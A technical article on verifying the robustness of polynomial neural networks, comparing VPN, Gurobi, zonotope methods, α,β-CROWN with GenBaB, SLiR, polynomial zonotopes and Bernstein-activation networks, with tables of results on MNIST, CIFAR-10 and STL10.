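VPN can verify small networks of low degree, sometimes in about a second per image, but at degree 8 it proves almost nothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested it on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10. They trained the networks with ordinary gradient descent and ran the experiments on one V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. Each verification problem had a time limit of 60 seconds, or 120 seconds when they compared bounding methods. VPN checks the elapsed time only between steps of its search, so it can exceed the limit.

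### Degree 2, against an exact solver

Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, can find the global minimum of a quadratic function even if it is not convex. The margin of a degree-2 network is quadratic, so Gurobi provides a check on VPN's answers. The networks in this test had 16 neurons per step. The table covers only images that each network classified correctly, and times are averages in seconds.

| Images | Radius | VPN: robust | VPN: not robust | VPN: undecided | VPN time | Gurobi: robust | Gurobi: not robust | Gurobi time |
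|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.013 | 890 | 71 | 0 | 1.78 | 890 | 71 | 15.13 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 267 | 682 | 12 | 1.43 | 270 | 691 | 6.25 |
| MNIST | 0.06 | 155 | 790 | 16 | 1.5 | 162 | 799 | 4.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 277 | 183 | 0 | 1.0 | 277 | 183 | 250.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 28 | 427 | 5 | 0.92 | 31 | 429 | 87.93 |
| STL10 | 1/255 | 113 | 246 | 3 | 3.61 | out of memory | | |
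| STL10 | 4/255 | 1 | 360 | 1 | 1.39 | out of memory | | |

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1/255, VPN reached the same totals as Gurobi about 250 times faster. At the larger radii, VPN ran out of time on a few images. According to Gurobi's totals, 13 of the 33 MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that VPN left undecided were robust, and the other 20 had counterexamples that gradient descent missed.

Some of the speed difference comes from the set-up. VPN stopped as soon as it had determined the sign of the minimum, while Gurobi ran until it found the minimum itself. VPN also ran on a GPU, which Gurobi does not use for this kind of problem.

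Gurobi's memory failure has more to do with how the problem was written than with the solver itself. The experiment expanded the margin into the form $z^\top Q z + q^\top z + c$, and for STL10 the matrix $Q$ takes up about 6 gigabytes. But the margin depends on the image only through 32 weighted sums. We could give Gurobi those sums as extra variables, defined by 32 linear equations, and write the margin as 16 products, which takes fewer than a million coefficients. Because Gurobi also accepts products in its constraints, the same method would let it handle higher degrees one step at a time. Gurobi might still be slow, but the experiment doesn't show that a general solver must fail on large images.

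These networks are also poor classifiers. The CIFAR-10 network classifies 46% of images correctly, and VPN proves robustness for 27.7% at 1/255 and 2.8% at 4/255.

### Three ways to bound the margin

For a harder test, the researchers kept VPN's search and changed only how it computes lower bounds. They compared VPN's convex bounds with interval propagation and with DeepT-Fast, Bonaert and colleagues' 2021 method for verifying transformers.

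DeepT-Fast uses zonotopes, which describe each quantity as a central value plus multiples of noise terms between $-1$ and 1. Different quantities can share a noise term, so the method remembers some of the dependence between them. For example, if $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$, we can write $x = 0.5 + 0.5e$. The polynomial from the earlier interval example then becomes

$$x^2 - x + 0.3 = 0.05 + 0.25e^2.$$

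The terms in $e$ cancel. A simple zonotope method replaces $e^2$ with a new noise term between $-1$ and $1$, which gives a lower bound of $-0.2$, compared with $-0.7$ from interval propagation.

The researchers first measured the bounds on the whole input box, without splitting it, for MNIST networks of degree 2 to 7 with 25 neurons per step. VPN's bounds were the tightest at small radii for every degree. DeepT-Fast's bounds were tighter than those from interval propagation throughout. Interval propagation beat VPN only when both the degree and the radius were high. The researchers point out that at radii around 0.1, an attack finds counterexamples so easily that little is left to verify.

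This fits the limit on VPN's error, which is $\alpha d \epsilon^2$ for $d$ inputs and radius $\epsilon$. At degree 2, $\alpha$ does not depend on the radius, so a radius ten times smaller makes the limit a hundred times smaller. At higher degrees, $\alpha$ also increases as the radius grows, and VPN's bounds deteriorate quickly.

VPN's advantage over zonotopes probably comes from how it combines neurons. A zonotope method gives each product its own new noise term, so the errors of all the neurons add up in the margin. VPN adds the neurons' second derivatives, then takes the largest eigenvalue of the sum. If the weight vectors of different neurons are orthogonal, the worst single neuron determines that eigenvalue, however many neurons there are.

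The next table shows the results of using these bounds in a full search on convolutional networks. All figures except the radius are percentages of the test images. The upper bound is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the search found no counterexample.

| Images | Degree | Accuracy | Radius | Intervals | DeepT-Fast | VPN | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
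| MNIST | 4 | 98.6 | 0.015 | 0.0 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| MNIST | 4 | 98.6 | 0.026 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 63.5 | 1/255 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 63.5 | 2/255 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 62.6 | 1/255 | 0.0 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 62.6 | 2/255 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| STL10 (360 images) | 4 | 38.1 | 1/255 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

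Interval propagation verified no images. DeepT-Fast did well on MNIST at the smaller radius, but its results on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply when the radius doubled from 1/255 to 2/255. VPN came within about two percentage points of the upper bound in every case except the degree-4 CIFAR-10 network at 2/255.

VPN's bounds take much longer to compute than DeepT-Fast's. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepT-Fast averaged less than 4 seconds per image, while VPN averaged between 50 and 275 seconds in the rows above. On STL10, VPN needed 2,481 seconds, or about 41 minutes, so the researchers used only 360 images. Nine rival classes at the limit of 120 seconds each would take only 18 minutes, so some single steps must have run far past the limit.

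### Higher degrees and larger images

The two CIFAR-10 networks are almost equally accurate, but at 2/255 VPN leaves 2.1% of the images undecided for the degree-2 network and 14.0% for the degree-4 network. The degree-4 network's true robust accuracy is between 16.5% and 30.5%, so it could be more or less robust than the degree-2 network. Besides its higher degree, the degree-4 network has larger filters and twice as many channels.

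The paper's appendix has a cleaner comparison between two fully connected MNIST networks, one with degree 5 and 81 neurons per step, the other with degree 8 and 70 neurons per step. They have similar accuracies (96.2% and 96.7%) and upper bounds (91.1% and 91.6%), but VPN verified 88.0% of the images for the degree-5 network and 0.6% for the degree-8 network.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute this failure to the interval errors that build up in VPN's bounds on the second derivatives. They acknowledge that their method does not scale to high degrees and is far from verifying the best deep polynomial networks, but they cite evidence that low-degree networks can perform comparably well. Their own CIFAR-10 networks, however, do not exceed 63.5% accuracy.

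A longer time limit might settle some of the undecided images. The paper mentions experiments with different time limits, but its appendix does not contain them. At degree 8, a longer limit would probably change little, because splitting one pixel at a time tightens the bound so slowly.

Mixing the neurons between steps does not seem to hinder verification at low degree. On a degree-2 network with this mixing and 25 neurons per step, VPN verified 76.2% of images at a radius of 0.026, against an upper bound of 76.4%.

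The appendix also tests the effect of image size. The researchers trained the same degree-4 design, with 25 neurons per step, on STL10 images at three resolutions. These are the results at a radius of 1/255, again in percent:

| Image size | Accuracy | Verified | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 × 96 | 35.1 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| 64 × 64 | 35.6 | 11.7 | 12.6 |
| 32 × 32 | 31.8 | 17.9 | 18.0 |

They suggest that networks learn more robust features from smaller images, but the difference in pixel count may be enough to explain the result. The radius limits the change to each pixel, so an attacker with nine times as many pixels can make a change three times as large in Euclidean distance. The limit on VPN's error, $\alpha d \epsilon^2$, is nine times larger for the same $\alpha$.

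### Beside ReLU networks

The appendix compares VPN with β-CROWN, using a standard set of ReLU benchmarks. The researchers trained a matching polynomial network for each ReLU network. For convolutional networks, the two have the same number of convolutional layers; for the others, the polynomial's degree equals the number of ReLU layers. The researchers took β-CROWN's results from its 2021 paper and used the same radius for both networks in each pair.

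| Images | ReLU network | Verified | Upper bound | Polynomial network | Verified | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 layers of 100 | 69.9% | 84.2% | degree 5, 30 neurons | 24.7% | 81.1% |
| MNIST | 5 layers of 200 | 77.4% | 90.1% | degree 5, 81 neurons | 88.0% | 91.1% |
| MNIST | 8 layers of 100 | 62.0% | 82.0% | degree 8, 24 neurons | 0.0% | 80.2% |
| MNIST | 8 layers of 200 | 73.5% | 91.1% | degree 8, 70 neurons | 0.6% | 91.6% |
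| MNIST | ConvSmall | 72.7% | 73.2% | convolutional, degree 2 | 3.5% | 12.1% |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 79.3% | 80.4% | convolutional, degree 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | 46.3% | 48.1% | convolutional, degree 2 | 15.7% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 51.6% | 55.0% | convolutional, degree 4 | 9.4% | 16.3% |

The ReLU network has the higher verified accuracy in seven of the eight pairs. The exception is the degree-5 network with 81 neurons, at a radius of 0.015. It has about as many weights as its ReLU counterpart and is slightly less accurate, but its verified accuracy is more than ten points higher. So at a moderate degree and a small radius, a polynomial network can be easier to verify, at least with the tools of 2021 and 2022.

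Verified accuracy depends on both the verifier and the network's robustness, and the upper bounds help to separate the two. In the first CIFAR-10 pair, at a radius of 2/255, β-CROWN verified almost three times as many images as VPN. But ordinary errors and counterexamples ruled out all but 16.1% of the images for the polynomial network. VPN verified 98% of the images that remained, and β-CROWN verified 96% of those that remained for the ReLU network. This polynomial network is less robust, but there is no sign that it is harder to verify. The degree-8 networks are the opposite case, since their upper bounds are about the same as those of the ReLU networks, but VPN could verify almost none of the remaining images.

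In each of the four fully connected pairs, the two networks have the same number of weights to within 2%, and their accuracies differ by less than three points. The convolutional pairs match less well. On CIFAR-10, ConvBig has about three times as many weights as its polynomial counterpart. The CIFAR-10 polynomial networks are also about five points less accurate than the ReLU networks.

Training probably matters more. On MNIST, ConvBig is less accurate than the polynomial network (92.9% against 98.0%), but β-CROWN proves 79.3% of images robust for ConvBig at a radius where every image fails for the polynomial network. This combination of lower accuracy and higher robustness is typical of networks trained to resist perturbations.

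The paper incidentally shows how much training can matter even for one design. Its degree-2 convolutional network for CIFAR-10 has two versions, with accuracies of 63.5% and 57.2%. At 2/255, VPN verified 25.4% of images for the first version and 15.7% for the second. A longer time limit cannot explain the difference, because the upper bound for the second version is 16.1%.

Comparisons with newer ReLU results are even less fair. The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition benchmark reached a verified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255, compared with VPN's 25.4%, but it started from a much higher ordinary accuracy and, unlike VPN's networks, had been trained in a way that made it easier to verify. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that complete verifiers can handle networks with up to 100,000 neurons within several minutes, but only if the training favoured certification.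 Researchers often develop training and verification methods for ReLU networks together. For example, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) trains networks for verified robustness and then proves their robustness by splitting ReLUs.

### What a matched experiment would hold fixed

Every pair of networks in the appendix differs in more than the activation. Even the fully connected polynomial networks use the raw image again at every step, have fewer neurons per layer, and were checked with a different verifier. A matched experiment would train two versions of one network, one with ReLUs and one with, say, squares in their place, using the same loss and tuning both to the same ordinary accuracy. It would test both on the same images and radii, with the same attack, GPU and time limit, and report the upper bound alongside the verified accuracy.

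The choice of verifier is less obvious. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN can split the input box into tens of thousands of pieces and bound many of them in parallel. Splitting the input would treat both networks alike but put the ReLU network at a disadvantage on images, where splitting neurons works much better. The experiment would therefore need a second run using the best available method for each network. The first run would show how the nonlinearity affects the bounds, and the second would be more useful to someone choosing between the two designs.

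*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs polynomial networks that are robust by design and tests α,β-CROWN on them. Even if the verifier runs out of time, the network is known to be robust. Of the several properties varied in the construction, two changed the results most clearly when the researchers raised the degree or reduced a buffer that seems to control how far the decision boundary stays from the input box. This part of the study varies only polynomial networks, so it measures the effect of a higher degree, not the effect of replacing a ReLU.

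## Can general-purpose verifiers handle products and powers?

General-purpose verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can bound products and powers, so they can handle polynomial networks. But splitting helps less on polynomial networks than on ReLU networks, because a split reduces the error in bounding a product or a square without removing it.

General-purpose verifiers represent a function as a computation graph, a sequence of elementary operations, each using the results of earlier ones. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains, linear bound propagation needs linear lower and upper bounds on each operation that hold while its inputs stay within known intervals. Weighted sums are already linear, so all the error in a polynomial network comes from the products and powers.

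### Linear bounds for squares and products

If $t$ lies between $l$ and $u$, then

$$2pt - p^2 \;\le\; t^2 \;\le\; (l+u)\,t - lu.$$

The upper bound is the chord, the straight line between the two ends of the curve. The lower bound is the tangent at $p$, and the verifier can choose $p$ freely, just as it chooses the slope $\alpha$ of the line below a ReLU. On $[0, 1]$, the tangent at $p = ½$ gives the earlier example, $x^2 - x + 0.3$, a constant lower bound of 0.05, which is its exact minimum. The tangent at 0 also gives the exact minimum of the sum of squares for which VPN would need $2^{449}$ boxes.

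For a product $xy$, let $x$ lie in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$. Neither $x - l_x$ nor $y - l_y$ is negative, so their product isn't either, and multiplying out $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$ gives the first of four bounds. The others follow in the same way from the other corners of the rectangle:

$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y,$$

$$xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y.$$

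These are the McCormick inequalities. A linear program can use all four at once, but bound propagation needs one lower plane and one upper plane. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) takes a weighted average of the two planes on each side and tunes the weights by gradient descent. For example, if both inputs lie in $[-1, 1]$, the upper planes are $x - y + 1$ and $-x + y + 1$, and averaging them equally gives the constant 1.

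A verifier can bound $t^2$ more tightly if it recognises the expression as a square. If it treats $t^2$ on $[-1, 1]$ as a product of two separate signals, the lower planes become $-2t - 1$ and $2t - 1$, the tangents at the two ends. Both equal $-1$ at $t = 0$, whereas the tangent at 0 gives the correct minimum, 0.

### How much a split gains

The table shows the largest gap between each operation and its upper bound. The product has two upper planes, so its gap is measured to the lower of the two. All inputs start in $[-1, 1]$, and every split is at the midpoint.

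| Operation | No split | One split | Each piece split again |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, t)$ | 0.5 | 0 | not needed |
| $t^2$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| $xy$ | 1 | 0.5 (split $x$) | 0.25 (split $y$ too) |

The gap is $w^2/4$ for a square on an interval of width $w$, and $w_x w_y/4$ for a product on a rectangle with sides $w_x$ and $w_y$. To reduce the gap to 0.01, a verifier needs ten equal pieces for the square and a hundred for the product, but only two for the ReLU.

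A verifier therefore never fully resolves a square or a product, and it may need a tolerance if the minimum is exactly zero. In a control theory example from the α,β-CROWN tutorial, the task is to prove that an energy-like quantity falls at every time step until the system comes to rest. At the resting point the change is exactly zero, so no box containing that point can have a strictly negative upper bound. The tutorial's code accepts any change below $10^{-6}$.

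Sometimes one split is enough. Take the margin $g(z) = 0.2 + z_1^2 - z_1 z_2$ from the VPN example, with both inputs in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and a true minimum of 0.1375. Without splitting, the best linear bound is $-0.05$. Now split $z_1$ at 0. Where $z_1$ is positive, one of the upper planes gives $z_1 z_2 \le z_1/2$, and the tangent at ¼ gives $z_1^2 \ge z_1/2 - 1/16$. Therefore

$$g(z) \;\ge\; 0.2 + \frac{z_1}{2} - \frac{1}{16} - \frac{z_1}{2} = 0.1375.$$

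By symmetry, the other half has the same bound, so two pieces give the exact answer. VPN's spectral-radius bound needed four boxes to prove the property. The two-piece bound is exact because the minimum lies on the edge $z_2 = 0.5$, where the plane touches the product, but most minima do not lie at such points.

### Splitting the inputs of any operation

Shi and colleagues built GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method for general nonlinearities, now part of α,β-CROWN. It can split the range of any signal that enters a nonlinear operation. In a product-based polynomial network, these signals include the weighted sums of pixels, which VPN cannot split. GenBaB adds each split condition to the linear bound with a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for ReLUs, so the regions it creates don't have to be boxes.

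The verifier has to decide where to split a signal. For a ReLU, it always splits at zero. For other operations, GenBaB looks for the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides of the split. It does this once per network, for a grid of possible intervals between $-5$ and 5, and stores the results in a table. Building the table took about one or two minutes for networks with a single kind of activation and about 12 minutes for those with products.

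The table is unnecessary for squares and products. The area between the chord and the best tangent of a square is $w^3/4$, and the volume between the planes of a product is $w_x^2 w_y^2/2$. In both cases, splitting in the middle minimizes the total over the two pieces. For higher powers, the best split point can be elsewhere. For $t^4$ on $[0, 1]$, it is above ½ because the curve bends most near 1.

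GenBaB also has to choose which signal to split. In the example above, splitting $z_1$ gives a bound of 0.1375, while splitting $z_2$ gives only 0.059, because splitting $z_1$ tightens both the square and the product. Computing the new bound for every candidate would be too slow in a large network, so GenBaB estimates it. During the first pass, it saves linear bounds on each signal in terms of the network's input. To score a split, it updates only the operations that directly use the signal, then substitutes the saved bounds to get a bound in terms of the input. An older rule, designed for ReLUs, stops one step before the split signal and ignores the remaining linear terms.

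This estimate made a large difference on networks with sine activations. On one with four layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN verified 4 of 100 difficult CIFAR-10 images without splitting. Splitting in the middle with the older rule raised this to 9, the new rule raised it to 56, and the table of splitting points raised it to 60.

### Do the splits on products help?

GenBaB's experiments include three kinds of network that use multiplication. LSTMs process their input in steps and multiply their memory by gates, signals between 0 and 1 that control how much of it to keep. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and multiply signals to combine information from different patches. The third kind plans the output of power plants (AC optimal power flow) and, like the competition's power-grid benchmark, comes with physical formulas to check.

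The table shows how many instances the verifier proved, with a limit of 300 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. The CIFAR-10 sets exclude images that an attack could get misclassified or that basic bound propagation could verify. The upper bound is the number of instances for which no attack succeeded.

| Network | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MNIST | 82 | has no ReLUs | 84 | 98 |
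| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 32 neurons | 16 | has no ReLUs | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 64 neurons | 9 | has no ReLUs | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Power flow | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

GenBaB helped most on the transformers, mainly because they also contain ReLUs. Across the four transformers, it proved 220 more instances than the verifier without splitting, and splitting ReLUs alone accounts for 213 of those. On the LSTMs, which have no ReLUs, GenBaB proved only two to five more instances, and it left at least 80 of the 100 images undecided on the two CIFAR-10 LSTMs. The LSTMs' sigmoid and tanh activations also contribute to the error, so these results don't isolate the effect of the products, but they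 give little reason to expect splitting to work as well on products as on ReLUs.

### Linear bounds for any activation

If a verifier has no dedicated bound for an activation function, it may have to break the function into simpler operations, which can lose the connection between them, as in the example of $t^2$ as a product. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, present a general way to avoid this, called SLiR. It fixes the slope $m$ of a line and shifts the line up or down until it bounds the function $f$ on the whole interval. The upper line is $mt + b$, where

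$$b = \max_{t \in [l,u]} \big(f(t) - mt\big).$$

The maximum of $f(t) - mt$ is either at an end of the interval or at a point where $f$ has slope $m$. If a formula gives those points, SLiR evaluates $f(t) - mt$ at each of them and at both ends. Otherwise it encloses $f$ between piecewise linear functions once, and uses those instead. Every slope gives a valid bound, so gradient descent can change the slope without a new proof each time.

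For $t^2$, this method recovers the bounds given earlier. The lower line with slope $m$ is the tangent at $m/2$. The best upper line is the chord, which has slope $l + u$, because an upper line with any other slope touches the curve at only one end and lies above the chord everywhere else. For $t^d$, the points where the curve has slope $m$ satisfy $d\,t^{d-1} = m$, which is easy to solve, so SLiR could bound any power activation as tightly as straight lines allow.

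The experiments did not include polynomial activations. The closest was $t \tanh(t)$, which looks like a square near zero. On 100 MNIST images with a radius of 8/255, SLiR verified 86 and α-CROWN 9, while an attack ruled out robustness for only 5. α-CROWN probably treats this activation as a product of $t$ and $\tanh(t)$, ignoring that both factors always have the same sign. On $[-1, 1]$, the product bounds then allow values down to $-0.76$, although the function is never negative. For GELU, for which α-CROWN has a dedicated bound, the difference was much smaller (75 against 70). Tighter bounds were not always enough. On CIFAR-10, neither tool verified any images for the network with $t \tanh(t)$, although the attack failed on 56.

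SLiR works on functions of one variable, so it would suit networks with power activations. The networks that VPN verifies multiply two different signals, so a verifier would still need bounds such as the McCormick planes to handle them.

### Keeping the polynomial

Polynomial zonotopes avoid linear bounds for products. They add products and powers of the noise terms to the ordinary zonotopes that DeepT-Fast uses. In the earlier zonotope example, replacing the $e^2$ in $0.05 + 0.25e^2$ with a new noise term lowered the bound to $-0.2$. A polynomial zonotope keeps $e^2$, which is never negative, so the minimum is 0.05.

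Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, use polynomial zonotopes for networks that take a graph as input, where both the node data and some of the connections may be uncertain. Such a network multiplies one uncertain matrix by another. They prove that polynomial zonotopes represent this product without approximation, provided that all the noise terms are shared ones that the method tracks through the network. However, multiplication can add many terms. If the two factors have $h_1$ and $h_2$ terms besides the central value, the product can have $h_1 + h_2 + h_1 h_2$.

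This growth is a serious problem for polynomial networks on images. A weighted sum over an MNIST image has 784 noise terms, one per pixel. Multiplying two such sums gives 616,224 terms, and multiplying by a third gives about 484 million. Combining equal terms reduces this to about 81 million, but the verifier has then only written out the network's polynomial and still has to find its minimum. Replacing small terms with new independent noise would shorten the list, but the result would no longer be exact.

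The method is much more practical when only a few quantities are uncertain. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) apply it in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* to networks built as analog circuits, where small manufacturing differences change the weights. They model each of their circuit's 64 possible weight values as a cubic polynomial in two transistor properties, plus a small error term. The verifier multiplies these uncertain weights by the uncertain signals in every layer. It still has to approximate the ReLU activations, so the output is a polynomial in the manufacturing parameters plus error terms. The network is not polynomial in its input.

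For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the analysis took 3.37 seconds per image on a home computer, while simulating 1,000 variations of the circuit took more than 23 hours on a workstation. The computed sets contained about 98 to 99.5% of the simulated outputs on average, depending on the network. They do not cover every possible circuit, because the model limits the two main parameters to three standard deviations from their usual values. Without variations, the same convolutional network classified 93% of test images correctly. The analysis could verify 64% when the parameters stayed within two standard deviations and 28% within three.

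They also tried ordinary zonotopes, which required reducing part of the model to degree 1. On one example from a flower-classification dataset, the polynomial zonotope proved the correct class, but the ordinary zonotope was too large to do so. Keeping the higher-degree terms can therefore help, though this is a single example on a network with only eight hidden neurons.

### On purely polynomial networks

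None of these experiments with GenBaB, SLiR or polynomial zonotopes includes a network made only of weighted sums, products and powers. The closest evidence is in the previous section. DeepT-Fast verified fewer images than VPN, and α,β-CROWN's results on specially constructed polynomial networks depended on the degree. Neither result shows whether α,β-CROWN would do better than VPN on VPN's own networks.

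A rough calculation suggests why the answer isn't obvious. Suppose a degree-2 network has 784 input pixels and 16 neurons, and each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. Suppose also that every input weight is $c$ or $-c$, that all 32 weight vectors are orthogonal, and that the margin adds or subtracts the 16 products. With a radius of $\epsilon$, each sum has a range of width $2 \cdot 784\,c\epsilon$, so the largest gap for one product is $784^2 c^2 \epsilon^2$. The gaps of all 16 products can add up, as they do for zonotopes. VPN limits its error to half the gap of one product, so it starts with a limit 32 times smaller than the sum of the 16 gaps.

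Splitting the sums would reduce the error faster than splitting pixels. GenBaB could match VPN's starting limit by splitting one factor of each product five times, or 80 successive splits in total, and could halve that limit with another 16. VPN would have to split 523 pixels to halve its limit. Both searches would be infeasible if they had to keep every piece, since even 80 splits can produce $2^{80}$ pieces, so the result would depend on how many pieces each verifier can discard early.

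## Can a polynomial activation be designed to give tight bounds?

Designers can choose a polynomial activation whose range is easy to compute, and the resulting networks often have much tighter bounds than ReLU networks of the same shape. The evidence is strongest for networks that model or control physical systems. The advantage is smaller for image classifiers, and it mostly disappears for convolutional networks when researchers train both the polynomial and ReLU versions to be verifiable.

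### Reading a range from the coefficients

The idea is to write each polynomial in the Bernstein basis. On an interval $[l, u]$, every polynomial of degree at most $n$ has exactly one expression of the form

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} c_k\, b_k(x), \qquad b_k(x) = \binom{n}{k} \frac{(x-l)^k (u-x)^{n-k}}{(u-l)^n}.$$

The numbers $c_k$ are the Bernstein coefficients. On the interval, the functions $b_k$ are never negative and add up to 1, so $p(x)$ is a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest of them. This property is called range enclosure, and using it takes only one pass through the $n + 1$ coefficients.

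For $p(x) = x^2 - x$ on $[0, 1]$, plain interval arithmetic puts $x^2$ and $x$ in $[0, 1]$ and their difference in $[-1, 1]$. The three Bernstein basis functions are $(1-x)^2$, $2x(1-x)$ and $x^2$. Since $x^2 - x = -\tfrac12 \cdot 2x(1-x)$, the coefficients are $0$, $-0.5$ and $0$, so the range is within $[-0.5, 0]$.

The second useful property is subdivision: the coefficients on a smaller interval follow from the old ones by repeated averaging. To cut $[0, 1]$ in half, we average neighbouring coefficients until one number is left:

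$$(0,\; -0.5,\; 0) \;\to\; (-0.25,\; -0.25) \;\to\; (-0.25).$$

The first entries of the three rows, $0, -0.25, -0.25$, are the coefficients on the left half, and the last entries in reverse order, $-0.25, -0.25, 0$, are those on the right half. Together they give $[-0.25, 0]$, the exact range. The first and last coefficients always equal the polynomial's values at the ends of the interval, so the enclosure is exact whenever the smallest and largest coefficients are at the ends.

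Without subdivision, Bernstein coefficients can give bounds as loose as those from interval arithmetic. The coefficients of $t^2$ on $[-1, 2]$ are $1$, $-2$ and $4$, which give the bounds $[-2, 4]$, the same as the interval rule for products. Splitting the interval at zero gives the exact range, $[0, 4]$.

### Fixing the intervals during training

Khedr and Shoukry use these polynomials as activations in *DeepBern-Nets*. Each neuron has its own coefficients, learned along with the network's weights. The designer chooses the degree.

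A Bernstein polynomial is defined on an interval, so training also has to determine the range of every neuron's input. Interval arithmetic carries the range of the pixels, say $[0, 1]$, through the first weighted sums to give the intervals for the first layer of activations. The smallest and largest coefficients of each activation then bound its output, and these bounds go on to the next layer. Training recomputes the intervals at every step because the weights change, then keeps the last ones fixed. This adds between 0.2 and 5 times the ordinary training time, but no valid image can push a neuron's input outside its interval. That rules out the overflows that Kern and colleagues found in encrypted networks whose ranges came from sample data.

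The Bernstein basis also makes high-degree activations easier to train. The slope of $x^n$ grows quickly once $x$ exceeds 1, which can make gradients explode. On an interval at least 1 wide, the slope of a degree-$n$ Bernstein activation is at most $2n$ times its largest coefficient, both in absolute value.

Bern-IBP verifies robustness around one image by running interval bound propagation with a different rule for the activations. The small input box gives each neuron a narrower range than its stored interval, so Bern-IBP computes the Bernstein coefficients on the narrower range by subdivision and uses their minimum and maximum as bounds on the activation's output. Suppose a neuron computes $x^2 - x$, its stored interval is $[0, 1]$, and the allowed images restrict its input to $[0.4, 0.6]$. The new coefficients are $-0.24$, $-0.26$ and $-0.24$, so the output is in $[-0.26, -0.24]$. The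 true range is $[-0.25, -0.24]$, and plain intervals give $[-0.44, -0.04]$. Narrowing the interval to a fifth of its stored width makes the error of the Bernstein bound 25 times smaller.

Bern-IBP never splits the problem, so it is sound but incomplete.

### Robustness on images

Khedr and Shoukry first tested Bern-IBP on convolutional networks that they had trained on attacked images. This training makes a network more robust but is not designed to make it easy to verify. The table gives percentages of test images, and the upper bound is the share that the network still classified correctly under a 100-step gradient attack.

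| Images | Degree per activation | Accuracy | Radius | Verified | Upper bound | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 97.2 | 0.01 | 88.7 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
| MNIST | 4 | 97.2 | 0.03 | 72.1 | 92.5 | 1.4 |
| MNIST | 4 | 97.2 | 0.1 | 65.2 | 75.3 | 1.4 |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.1 | 0.01 | 80.2 | 95.4 | 2.1 |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.1 | 0.03 | 56.5 | 90.6 | 2.1 |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.1 | 0.1 | 72.4 | 78.6 | 2.0 |
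| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 46.8 | 1/255 | 27.7 | 33.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 46.8 | 2/255 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.7 | 1/255 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.7 | 2/255 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 4.3 |

Plain interval propagation verified no images on any of these networks, as happened with VPN's product-based networks. A few seconds is very fast for the last network, which has more than 1.2 million parameters. These networks also have far higher degrees than VPN could handle, since two layers of degree-4 activations already give degree 16.

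Some verified accuracies rise with the radius. This is impossible for a single network, because a proof at a larger radius also covers the smaller ones, so the researchers probably trained a separate network for each radius. The gap between verified accuracy and the upper bound ranges from 2 to 34 percentage points, so Bern-IBP is not tight on every network.

This experiment shows the effect of the bounding method, since both methods ran on the same networks. None of these were ReLU networks, so it doesn't show the effect of replacing ReLUs. For that comparison, Khedr and Shoukry cite earlier reports that most verifiers struggle with ReLU networks trained on attacked images.

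Their second experiment comes closer. They trained Bernstein versions of six network designs from the benchmark in the *SoK* survey, adding Bern-IBP's bounds to the training loss to make the networks easier to verify. The ReLU results come from the survey, which trained its networks with a similar loss based on CROWN-IBP, a combination of interval bounds and CROWN. Each cell gives the verified accuracy in percent, first for the Bernstein network and then for the survey's best ReLU result.

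| Design | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A | 72 / 68 | 31 / 25 | 38 / 33 | 28 / 27 |
| Fully connected B | 86 / 85 | 57 / 54 | 39 / 37 | 26 / 25 |
| Fully connected C | 80 / 80 | 51 / 22 | 36 / 32 | 31 / 30 |
| Convolutional A | 95 / 95 | 82 / 88 | 45 / 46 | 31 / 34 |
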